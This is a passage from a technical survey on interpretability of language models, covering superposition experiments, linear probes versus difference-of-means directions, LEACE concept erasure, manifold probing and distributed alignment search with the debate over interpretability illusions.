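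Image classifiers have sources of error besides overlapping directions. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output and tested whether the overlap between class directions predicted how an attack would shift the scores of uninvolved classes. With ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Strong weight decay had a similar effect to narrowing the layer. It cut the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

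However, Shi and colleagues note that the classifiers' robustness to attack stayed low and roughly constant as the layer widened. Since widening the layer did reduce the overlap, attacks must also work by other means. Stevinson and colleagues, who tested no language models, claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

### Pushing hidden states off a plateau

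If layers compute with overlapping features, they have to remove the errors that interference introduces without removing the features themselves. Later layers should then respond more strongly to a push along a feature's direction than to an equally large push along a mixture of two such directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this. They relied on the plateaus that error correction should produce, where small edits have little effect. Their procedure has four steps:

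1. Take the hidden state after layer 2 at the last token of a five-token piece of web text.
2. Rotate it by an angle α towards a chosen direction, keeping its length the same.
3. Run the remaining layers and measure how far the hidden state moves at the second-to-last layer.
4. Take the median over 30 texts and find the smallest α at which it passes a threshold. This is the *plateau-breaking angle*.

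They measure this angle for two directions d₁ and d₂, after making them orthogonal, and for mixtures of the form cos φ d₁ + sin φ d₂. The threshold is half of the largest effect that the weaker of the two directions can produce. They then find the exponent p that best fits

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1,

where α₁ and α₂ are the plateau-breaking angles of the two pure directions and α is that of the mixture. The curve is a *superellipse*. With p = 2 it is an ordinary ellipse, and it bulges towards a rectangle as p grows. For two equally sensitive directions, the formula implies that sin α for an equal mixture is 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times its value for a pure direction:

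| Exponent p | Extra push needed for an equal mixture |
|---|---|
| 2 | none |
| 2.3 | 5% |
| 2.4 | 6% |
| 3 | 12% |
| ∞ | 41% |

Superposition requires an exponent p above 2. At p = 2, the response depends on a quadratic form vᵀAv in the perturbation v. The matrix A has at most as many nonzero eigenvalues as the hidden state has dimensions, so the response can favour at most that many directions over their mixtures. This limit does not apply when p is above 2.

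The results for six kinds of direction in Gemma 2 9B were:

| Kind of direction | How to obtain it | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Average difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| SAE latents | Decoder vectors of the most active latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO | Search for the directions that most change a later layer | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
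| Random differences | Average difference between randomly paired texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components | PCA of 10,000 hidden states | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | Uniform draw from all directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The random differences are the most careful control, because they inherit the covariance of real hidden states and lack only a shared concept. The contrastive result also held in five other models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across these models and every change to the layers, texts and measures of effect. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily to 2.

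The same test gave an exponent between 3 and 3.4 in a small denoising network whose true features were known. The exponent dropped to between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions that had a cosine of only about 0.8 with the true ones. The exponents measured in language models may therefore be too low because the candidate directions are only approximately right. But the small network has two layers and an unusual activation function, so its exact values do not apply to language models.

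The difference between candidates and controls is consistent but small, since an exponent of 2.4 means that an equal mixture needs only about 6% more push. It shows that later layers treat these directions differently from mixtures of them, which is necessary for error correction of this kind. It does not show that features outnumber dimensions, because a model with a few thousand orthogonal features, each with its own threshold, would also have an exponent above 2. The experiment also used only 33 contrastive directions in a model with 3,584 dimensions.

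Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim discuss two other explanations for the plateaus. They may reflect a general robustness unrelated to interference, or ordinary hidden states may lie on a curved surface, with later layers moving any state that strays from the surface back onto it. They also warn against using the exponent to find features. In preliminary experiments, they searched for the directions with the highest exponents, and some of those they found did not otherwise behave like features.

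### More functions than neurons?

Researchers have also looked for computation in superposition in much smaller trained networks, where they can trace every weight. Shi and colleagues recount that Elhage and colleagues trained one in 2022 that computes the absolute values of sparse inputs with shared neurons. A later network, described in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), became the subject of a dispute because it seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. It takes 100 numbers, most of them zero, and has to return x + ReLU(x) for each. The naive solution assigns one neuron to each of 50 inputs and ignores the other 50, but the trained network had a lower loss. The paper already gave this a separate name, *compressed computation*, because the solution seemed to depend less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should.

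Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an accident of the design. The network first writes its inputs into a 1,000-dimensional residual stream along fixed random directions, which overlap slightly. Each value read back from the stream therefore contains a little of the other inputs. The neurons can lower the loss by correcting this error, which is a linear task and has nothing to do with computing ReLUs. In effect they have to fit

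y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the *mixing matrix* M contains the corrections.

When Bhagat and colleagues set the mixing matrix M to zero, the advantage over the naive solution disappeared. A network trained with M also lost the advantage when they continued training it without M, so M had not just helped training find a better way to compute ReLUs. With random mixing matrices, the advantage grew as the entries increased in size to about 0.03, then shrank. The neurons read and wrote mostly within the 50 strongest directions of M. Weights derived from M alone beat the naive solution but not the trained network, so Bhagat and colleagues could not explain the whole solution.

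*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, by the two researchers behind the plateau test, removes the residual connection and the mixing matrix with it. Training on squared error still gave the naive solution, but training on the fourth power of the error did not, nor did any other power they tried from 2.5 to 8. Higher powers penalise large errors more heavily relative to small ones, which favours sharing neurons. Suppose the naive solution has an error of 0.5 on half of the inputs and none on the rest, while a network that shares its neurons has an equal error on every input. The sharing network has the lower loss if its error is below 0.35 under squared error, or below 0.42 under the fourth power.

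In the network trained on the fourth power, each input activates its own set of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 sets. To test whether these sets identify the inputs, the activations caused by one input were moved onto the neurons of another. The largest output then always belonged to the second input. The naive solution's loss is 28 times the trained network's. Using only the sets and three numbers (one weight for neurons in a set, one for neurons outside it and a scale for the output) gives a loss 13% higher than the trained network's.

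The arrangement resembles the random subsets in the construction by Hänni and colleagues, but it was learned in training. The match is inexact because this network computes ReLUs of continuous values in a single layer with no error correction, and its outputs are on average about a fifth too small. Language models also minimise a different loss, next-token cross-entropy, and these experiments don't show whether that loss favours sharing neurons among features or neglecting some features.

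## Finding the subspace from labelled examples

The most direct way to locate a feature is to start with a property we can name, such as whether a statement is true or when a song came out. We collect texts for which we know the property's value, record the hidden states, and look for the part of them that varies with that value. The calculations are short, and most of the work is choosing the examples.

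### Choosing the token and the layer

A model has one hidden state per token at each layer, and most of them have little to do with any given property. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) narrowed down which ones to examine by swapping hidden states between prompts. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two statements labelled TRUE and FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada" for the model to label. They then replaced one hidden state at a time with its counterpart from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and measured how far the model's preference moved towards "TRUE".

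Three groups of hidden states had a large effect. The first, at the city name, probably encodes the city. The last, at the end of the prompt, already encodes the answer word. The middle group, at the statement's last word and full stop, is the most likely of the three to encode whether the statement is true, so Marks and Tegmark used the hidden states at the full stop in layer 15. At the last word, the largest differences between states sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether or not they were true.

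For a known mechanism, the architecture narrows the choice further. An attention head in layer 20 reads only the hidden states that enter layer 20, so finding a property elsewhere with a probe doesn't help explain that head.

### Balanced examples and the difference of means

Let z be 1 for examples with the property and 0 for the rest, and suppose that

h = z w + g₁u₁ + g₂u₂ + … + noise,

where w is the writing direction we want and the g's are the values of other features with writing directions u₁, u₂ and so on. Averaging the hidden states in each group and subtracting gives

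μ₁ − μ₀ = w + Δ₁u₁ + Δ₂u₂ + …,

where each Δ is the difference between the two groups in the average value of that feature. The other features can be strong, and they can overlap with w. As long as they have the same average in both groups, they cancel, and the difference of means is the writing direction.

It is hard to match true and false statements on every property except truth. In simple statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the text, so the difference of means also contains whatever encodes likely text. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, since "France" is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", even though it makes the statement false.

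In one middle layer of LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the axis separating true from false statements was nearly orthogonal to the axis separating true from false negations of those statements. They suggest that the model represents both truth and close association (Beijing goes with China). If it writes truth as a vector t and association as a vector a, the difference of means is t + a for plain statements and t − a for negated ones. These differences are orthogonal when t and a are equally long, and their average is t. Mixing statements with their negations therefore removes the association confound, but not other confounds.

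### Why a probe gives a different direction

A linear probe fits weights v and a constant b so that v·h + b predicts the label, usually with a penalty λ|v|² on large weights. If both groups have a Gaussian spread with the same covariance Σ, the best weights are proportional to

Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give a two-dimensional example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. The group means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first coordinate contains the signal. Within each group the coordinates have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The formula gives weights proportional to (1, 2). The second coordinate contains no information about the label, but it gets twice the weight of the first because adding it cancels much of the first coordinate's noise. This raises the correlation with the label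 from 0.83 to 0.92. The weight vector is therefore 63 degrees away from the writing direction, which lies along the first coordinate axis.

An imbalance in the examples affects the difference of means and the probe differently. Suppose the writing directions are w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), as in the first section, and feature 2 is present on 80% of the inputs with feature 1 and on 20% of those without it. The difference of means is then w₁ + 0.6w₂ = (1.36, 0.48), which is 19 degrees from w₁. If there is little other noise, the probe still recovers the right reading direction, (1, −0.75), because feature 2 varies within each group and the fit cancels it. With more noise, the probe partly relies on feature 2 to predict the label. If the two features always occur together, no method can separate them.

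A probe's direction also depends on the penalty used to fit it. With fewer examples than dimensions, Σ has no inverse, and a penalised fit gives a direction of roughly (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). As λ grows, this direction turns towards the difference of means, so a reader can learn little from it unless the probe's author also reports the penalty.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) tested both estimates in image classifiers. They inserted artificial concepts, such as a printed timestamp, into images and found the true direction by comparing the same image with and without the concept. The difference of means was closer to this direction in every convolutional layer they tested, on all three datasets, but the classifier weights separated the images better. In language models, Marks and Tegmark found that the two methods were about equally accurate, but the difference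 of means had more effect on the model's answers.

### Control tasks

In thousands of dimensions, a probe can fit almost any labels. It can even do well on new sentences by memorising which label goes with which word, if the same words appeared in training. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) checks for this by training the same kind of probe on a control task, in which every distinct word has a fixed random label. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. For parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

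Although high selectivity is reassuring, low selectivity is hard to interpret. The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached 74% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels, only 20 points below its accuracy on the real ones, even though other tests had suggested that it learned little by itself. The paper attributes this to the false assumption that hidden states contain nothing useful for a random task. Hidden states contain the word's identity, and each word's random label depends only on that identity.

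A control should test for the shortcut a probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a written chain of reasoning recover the right answer when patched into another run. Earlier positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than this control. The average gap in AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, was 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

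For numerical properties, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the target values ten times and reports 1 − (probe error / average shuffled error). A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the probe does no better than with shuffled values.

### Erasing every linear trace

A successful probe gives one direction that predicts the label, but there may be others. *Null It Out* (2020) looks for them by *iterative nullspace projection*. This method trains a classifier, projects the hidden states onto the subspace orthogonal to its weights, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats until classifiers can no longer predict the label.

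This overcounts, because it removes reading directions and leaves much of the written signal in place. In the example from Haufe and colleagues, projecting out the probe direction (1, 2) changes the difference of means from (3, 0) to (2.4, −1.2), which is 89% as long. Projecting out the difference of means instead leaves no difference between the means. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection hid gender in word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method, and changed the other relations between words less.

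*LEACE* (2023) (short for least-squares concept erasure) proves why. For any set of classes, these statements are equivalent:

- No linear predictor does better than a constant one, under any convex loss.
- Every class has the same mean hidden state.
- Every coordinate of the hidden state has zero covariance with every class label.

The main step uses Jensen's inequality. Under a convex loss, replacing all of a linear predictor's outputs for one class with their average never increases the loss, and that average is the output at the class mean. If all the class means are equal, the replacement gives every class the same output, so a constant predictor does at least as well as the linear one.

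With k classes, the differences between the means span at most k − 1 dimensions, and removing those is enough. Of all the linear maps, with or without a constant shift, that equalise the means, LEACE uses the one that changes the hidden states least on average:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

Here μ is the overall mean, and W = Σ^(−1/2) rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions (Σ is now the covariance of all the states together). P projects onto the differences between the rescaled class means, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a yes/no property with δ = μ₁ − μ₀, the formula reduces to

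r(h) = h − (v·(h − μ))δ, with v = Σ⁻¹δ / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

This is the clean deletion from the first section, with v as the reading direction and δ as the writing direction. In Haufe's example, it turns (h₁, h₂) into (−2h₂, h₂), replacing the first coordinate with the best guess from the second. The mean squared change is 2.67, compared with 3.27 for setting the first coordinate to zero. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that subtracting the projection onto the difference of means gives the same result as LEACE when the hidden states have mean zero and uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, conditions that real hidden states seldom meet.

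To erase 18 parts of speech from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of iterative projection removed 360, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than the baseline, so the number of rounds is a poor measure of how many dimensions a property occupies. When LEACE erased parts of speech from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. A cruder eraser that ignores correlations between coordinates raised the loss to 3.24, so much of the damage it did must have come from removing information other than part of speech.

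The theorem does not rule out recovering the property with a nonlinear probe, which can still separate the classes if, for example, one lies at 0 and the other is split evenly between −1 and 1. The guarantee also covers only convex losses, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that AUROC is not a convex loss. If every negative example scores 0, while 90% of the positives score 1 and the rest score −9, the class means are equal but the AUROC is 0.9. The erased subspace also contains every feature correlated with the label in the sample, so unbalanced examples distort an eraser just as they distort a difference of means.

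### Continuous properties: the Manifold Probe

LEACE also accepts a numerical label, such as a year, but then removes only what is linearly correlated with the year itself. A component that peaks in the 1980s and falls off on both sides could remain. To remove it, one could add functions of the year as extra labels, if one knew which functions the model represents.

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, learns the functions from the data. Like the additive mixture of manifolds, the Manifold Probe assumes that h = φ(z) + everything else, where φ(z) is the point for the value z. It also assumes that z is independent of everything else in the hidden state. The procedure is:

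1. Choose a flexible family of smooth functions of z. Modell uses splines, which are smoothly joined pieces of polynomials.
2. Find the function f₁, the reading direction v₁ and the constant b₁ that minimise the sum over all examples of (f₁(z) − v₁·h − b₁)², plus penalties for large weights and for wiggly functions. Require f₁ to have mean zero and variance one, because otherwise f₁ = 0 would win.
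3. Find f₂ in the same way, but uncorrelated with f₁, and continue until the new functions no longer predict anything on held-out examples.
4. Regress the hidden states on each function. The resulting vector w_k is the average of f_k(z)(h − μ) over the examples, and is a writing direction.
5. Put the curve together as φ(z) = w₁f₁(z) + w₂f₂(z) + ….

For fixed penalties, steps 2 and 3 are a single eigenvalue problem. In practice, Modell fits the reading direction with the function held fixed, then the function with the direction held fixed, and repeats. This also makes it easy to choose the penalties from the data. With a yes/no property there is only one function to learn, so v₁ is an ordinary linear probe and w₁ is proportional to the difference of means.

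Modell applied the method to Llama 2-7b with 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and 17,381 places in the United States. The hidden states came from the last token of each name, and half of the examples were held out for testing. The most predictable function of time was almost exactly the year. After a rotation that makes the functions as localised as possible, the top five in layer 16 roughly separated the decades, with test R² values from 0.34 to 0.44. A linear reading therefore recovers the decade only partly. For places, the most predictable function had a higher R² than either latitude or longitude, and many of the rotated functions picked out individual states. In both datasets, R² rose through the first half of the layers and levelled off.

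To test steering, Modell added 100·φ(z) for each target year to the hidden state at the last token of a title, then asked the model for the release date. An answer within two years of the target counted as a success. Over 1,400 works, success was most likely at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade. The probability of success dropped sharply after layer 15 and matched that of unsteered runs by layer 20. The model still answered with a year nearly as often as it did without steering, except when steered towards the 1950s. The test shows that the curve can influence the answer, but not that following the curve works better than moving along a straight line, because the comparison was with unsteered runs.

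The method needs more examples than dimensions, perhaps tens of thousands for a large model. When there are fewer, Modell suggests first reducing the number of dimensions with PCA. The independence assumption is also hard to satisfy. For example, if films are more common in some decades than in others, the direction for "film" becomes part of the curve.

### Comparing candidate shapes

*Supervised multidimensional scaling* starts from a proposed shape and measures how well the hidden states fit it. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) expresses each shape as a table of ideal distances between labels. For example, for two dates separated by a fraction δ of the year, the ideal distance is δ for a line and 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)) for a circle. For clusters, the distance is 0 for equal labels and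 1 otherwise.

Classical multidimensional scaling turns these distances into coordinates, and a ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) finds the matrix M that best maps the hidden states to them. The fit on held-out examples is the *stress*,

S = Σ(|Mhᵢ − Mhⱼ| − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ²,

where both sums run over pairs of examples and dᵢⱼ is the ideal distance.

Each prompt described three people and the dates, times or durations of something they did, then asked a question such as who did it first. These are the values of −log S for Llama 3.2 3B, where higher is better:

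| Shape | Dates | Seasons | Durations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1.85 | 6.31 | 1.87 |
| Logarithmic line | 1.23 | 6.23 | 2.94 |
| Semicircle | 2.15 | 6.55 | 2.10 |
| Circle | 2.27 | 6.52 | 1.87 |
| Clusters | 0.46 | 6.85 | 1.16 |
| Best shape, shuffled labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

Dates fit a circle best, seasons fit clusters and durations fit a logarithmic line. The best fits were the same in Qwen and Gemma models. The arrangement at the end of the prompt also depended on the question. After the same sentences, the arrangement was a circle when the model had to find the earliest date and a set of clusters when the model had to find the person with a date in spring.

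The winning margins are often small, and Tiblias and colleagues needed 500 resamplings of the data to separate the leading shapes. They also note that their durations were spaced logarithmically, which may explain the result for durations. Nearly every shape scores well in the seasons column, because a linear map can send four tight clusters to any four points unless the clusters lie in a common plane. The same would apply to the seven days of the week. For properties with few values, a better test is to leave some of them out of the fit, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did with numbers.

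Tiblias and colleagues also added random noise within the fitted subspace, at the date's token in the first layer. Accuracy fell as the noise grew, even when the subspace had only two dimensions. The same kind of noise in random subspaces had no detectable effect below 100 dimensions. The fitted subspace therefore contains information that the model needs, but the noise would be just as harmful if the dates were unordered points. On questions about times of day, even noise in the whole hidden state did less harm, probably because the last token of "19:37" contains only the minutes.

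### How failure shows

- The probe does nearly as well with shuffled labels or on an untrained copy of the model. Its accuracy then comes from its own flexibility or from the input words.
- The direction changes a great deal when someone refits it on half of the examples or with another penalty. There are too few examples for the number of dimensions.
- The direction fails on new phrasing. Marks and Tegmark cite earlier truth probes that failed on statements containing "not". In LLaMA-2-13B, they found that true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction from those with "smaller", although the two agreed in the 70-billion-parameter model.
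- Several shapes fit about equally well, or the best shape is only the best of a short list. Supervised multidimensional scaling cannot find a shape that the analyst did not propose.

Even when a subspace passes all these checks, reading a property from it does not show that any mechanism uses it. In BERT, linear probes read parts of speech best in the earlier layers, but erasing that information with LEACE did little harm before layer 8 and the most harm in layer 11.

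## Finding the subspace by swapping activations between inputs

Labelled examples show which part of a hidden state varies with a property, but later layers may not use that part. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Feucht and colleagues used on month arithmetic, searches for the subspace using the model's response to swapped activations.

### The procedure

Suppose we think a model answers "Two days from Monday is" by storing the starting day and the number of days separately, then adding them. DAS tests this in five steps:

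1. Write the hypothesis as a small causal model, a program whose intermediate variables we can overwrite. Here the variables are the day D and the number N, and the output is D + N.
2. Choose a *base* input and a *source* input that differ in one variable. To test D, the base could be "Two days from Monday is" and the source "Two days from Friday is".
3. Work out what the causal model returns for the base when D takes its value from the source. The answer is Sunday.
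4. At a chosen layer and token, swap k rotated coordinates of the hidden state from the source run into the base run, then run the remaining layers.
5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to make "Sunday" more probable. Repeat over many pairs, leaving the model's own weights fixed.

If the columns of U are the k orthonormal directions, the new hidden state is

h* = h_base + UUᵀ(h_source − h_base),

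and training minimises the average of −log p(y* | h*), where y* is the answer from step 3. This is the interchange intervention from the first section, with a learned projector. The other coordinates keep their base values. In the version that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes, some of them form a leftover subspace for activity that has no effect on the behaviour.

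The score is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of held-out pairs on which the model's top answer after the swap is y*. If this is 100% for every variable, the model's top answer matches the hypothesis's prediction for every swap in the test.

A subspace can score highly even if it carries the finished answer rather than the day. When the two inputs differ only in the day, "Sunday" is also the source's own answer, so swapping either one gives the same result. The source "Three days from Friday is" distinguishes the two cases, because its own answer is Monday, but swapping only the day should still give Sunday.

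### How many dimensions to swap

The usual way to choose k is to train separately at several sizes and compare accuracy on held-out pairs, as in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025). A yes/no variable may need only one dimension. Larger subspaces also carry more information besides the variable's value, so it makes sense to choose the smallest k beyond which accuracy stops rising.

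Even a perfect score does not show that a subspace holds the variable itself. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, found perfect alignments for whether two items are equal and for whether one word entails another. But the entailment subspace split into smaller parts that encoded the identities of the words, while the equality subspace did not split this way.

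*Boundless DAS*, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the size along with the rotation, which saves a separate training run for each k. It gives the i-th rotated coordinate a weight

mᵢ = σ((i − a)/β) · σ((b − i)/β),

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and a and b are learned boundaries. The new coordinate is mᵢ times the source's value plus (1 − mᵢ) times the base's. Training gradually lowers the temperature β, which sharpens the boundaries. With β = 50, a coordinate ten places beyond b (and far from a) has a weight of about 0.45. With β = 0.1 its weight is practically zero. A loss that rewards only correct answers gives the search no reason to keep the subspace small, so the learned size is a poor estimate of how many dimensions a variable needs.

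### Which pronoun does the model choose?

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, used Boundless DAS to study how models keep track of pronouns. In a typical prompt, a technician goes by "they", a customer then goes by "she", and the model has to choose a pronoun for the technician. There are three hypotheses about what it does:

- *Group binding* retrieves the pronoun given for the technician, "they".
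- *Recency* repeats the latest pronoun, "she".
- *Stereotype* uses the pronoun the model associates with technicians, "he".

Trinley and colleagues built three datasets of 14,400 pairs. In each, two of the three hypotheses predict the same pronoun for the source, which is meant to isolate the third. They searched every second layer of six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, using 80% of the pairs for training. All three hypotheses scored well above the one-third expected from random guessing. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, the best layers reached 1.00 for group binding and recency and 0.90 for stereotype. These scores are somewhat inflated, because they used the same evaluation pairs to choose the best layer.

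A better test is whether each subspace works best on the dataset designed for it. Trinley and colleagues froze the learned rotations and scored each on all three datasets. The results for Qwen 2.5 7B were:

| Subspace trained for | Dataset isolating group binding | Dataset isolating recency | Dataset isolating stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group binding | 0.34 | 0.32 | **0.94** |
| Recency | **0.78** | **0.90** | 0.53 |
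| Stereotype | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.81 |

In all six models, the recency subspace scored highest on the recency dataset, but the group-binding subspace did not score highest on the group-binding dataset in any of them. Trinley and colleagues conclude that recency is distinct, while group binding and stereotype overlap.

Qwen's behavior without swaps gives further reason to doubt group binding. It normally chooses the correct pronoun only 52% of the time, and 43% when the prompt mentions a second person. When DAS trained on each dataset directly, group binding scored 0.92 to 0.96 in Qwen, so the swaps made the model follow the stated pronoun far more often than it normally does.

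The second reason comes from a separate experiment, the source of the paper's headline claim that the three mechanisms together account for 91 to 99.5% of behaviour. That figure measures how closely a weighted mixture of the three mechanisms' predictions matches the model's pronoun probabilities. It is not a DAS accuracy, because the experiment swaps whole hidden states with no learned rotation. Dropping group binding from the mixture made little difference in most models, and in OLMo 2 13B it improved the match from 0.953 to 0.975. So a variable can be easy to swap and still explain little of what the model normally does.

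### A change through an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how a swap can succeed along a direction the model doesn't use. Take a hidden state with two coordinates. Coordinate 1 varies with the concept but has no effect on the output. Coordinate 2 affects the output but is zero on every real input. Let the source be (1, 0) and the base (−1, 0), and swap along v = (1, 1)/√2. The source's reading along v is 1/√2 and the base's is −1/√2, a difference of √2. Adding √2 times v to the base gives

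(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

Coordinate 2 is now 1, a value it never takes on real inputs, and the output changes. The other possible swaps have no effect:

| Swap along | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| coordinate 1 | (1, 0) | unchanged |
| coordinate 2 | (−1, 0) | unchanged |
| (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | changed |
| both coordinates | (1, 0) | unchanged |

The combined direction correlates with the concept through coordinate 1 and affects the output through coordinate 2. Makelov and colleagues call coordinate 1 *causally disconnected* and coordinate 2 *dormant*. DAS searches for any direction that changes the output as predicted, so it can find such combinations.

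MLP layers can contain many of them. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP has 3,072 neurons but its output has only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron activations have no effect on anything later.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in sentences that mention Mary and John, then say that John gave some milk to someone. The model has to complete the sentence with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write which of the two names came first, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 read this to pick the right name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and seemed to contribute almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction on this MLP's neurons and another on the residual stream after layer 8, then tested both on sentences with new names and templates. They mainly measured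 what percentage of the model's preference for the right name (its log-odds over the repeated name) a swap removes. A value above 100% means that the average preference reverses.

| Swap | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: all neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP: DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream: whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
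| Residual stream: DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: DAS direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction eliminates most of its effect, and swapping the activations of all the MLP neurons slightly strengthens the right answer. The residual-stream direction passes both tests. No part of the residual stream is disconnected from every later component, so for the first test Makelov and colleagues removed the part that three of the name-reading heads cannot read.

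They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so finding such a direction gives little evidence about what the MLP learned. They expect similar directions in any MLP that lies between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it.

The same problem appeared in GPT-2 XL with directions trained to replace one fact with another, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The paper shows that swapping activations along one such direction has nearly the same effect as a rank-one change to the MLP's output weights, the kind of edit used to rewrite facts in a model. This could explain why rank-one edits also work in layers that don't appear to store the fact.

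### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion". They argue partly from a small network in the original paper, which turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and computes its output as 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The obvious direction for the input is h₃, or (0, 0, 1). Removing the part of that direction that has no effect on the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this remainder from x = 5 into x = 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the original effect, so the test would reject the right direction.

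The 20% figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length of 0.45. Rescaling it to length one, as in an ordinary swap, gives the full output of 5, contrary to a footnote in the reply. But the same is true of the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, because its connected part points the same way. Removing the disconnected part therefore cannot distinguish good directions from bad ones in a network with one output. Wu and colleagues are still right about the more general point that real hidden states usually vary in disconnected directions too, so a genuine feature direction can have a large disconnected part.

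They also object to the GPT-2 result, in which the MLP direction flipped only 4% of answers while a direction in the residual stream flipped 70%. They would treat 4% as a failure to find anything. They add that a large share of the preference can disappear without changing any behaviour. For example, half of it is gone if the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. In GPT-2, however, the average preference is about 33 to 1, and several components contribute to it. Makelov and colleagues argue that it matters if one component removes half of such a preference, even if the top answer stays the same.

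The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The matching causal model only returns the source's answer, and many directions could pass that test without generalising to other facts.

Wu and colleagues also used DAS to trace where the order of the names enters the residual stream. Accuracy was about 11% just before layer 8 and 69% just after it. Within the layer, it was about 48% for the attention output and zero for the MLP output. Each attention head scored 0% on its own, so the signal probably depends on several heads together.

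A successful swap still does not show that the model normally uses the same route, as the original paper argued, and the reply gives no reason to think that the MLP helps choose the name on ordinary inputs. The reply is still right that a disconnected part is not by itself evidence against a direction, and that low interchange accuracy on varied, held-out pairs would have exposed this particular case. Neither paper can rule out that the MLP contains two signals that normally cancel, although Makelov and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely to be common.

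### Why the map has to be restricted

DAS rotates the hidden state, but the definition of an interchange intervention would allow any invertible map φ. One would apply φ to both hidden states, swap some coordinates and apply φ⁻¹ to the result. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no restriction on φ, a network aligns perfectly with any algorithm for the task, given five assumptions:

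- There are countably many possible inputs.
- Different inputs have different hidden states in every layer.
- In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm can fit the order of the layers.
- The network solves the task.

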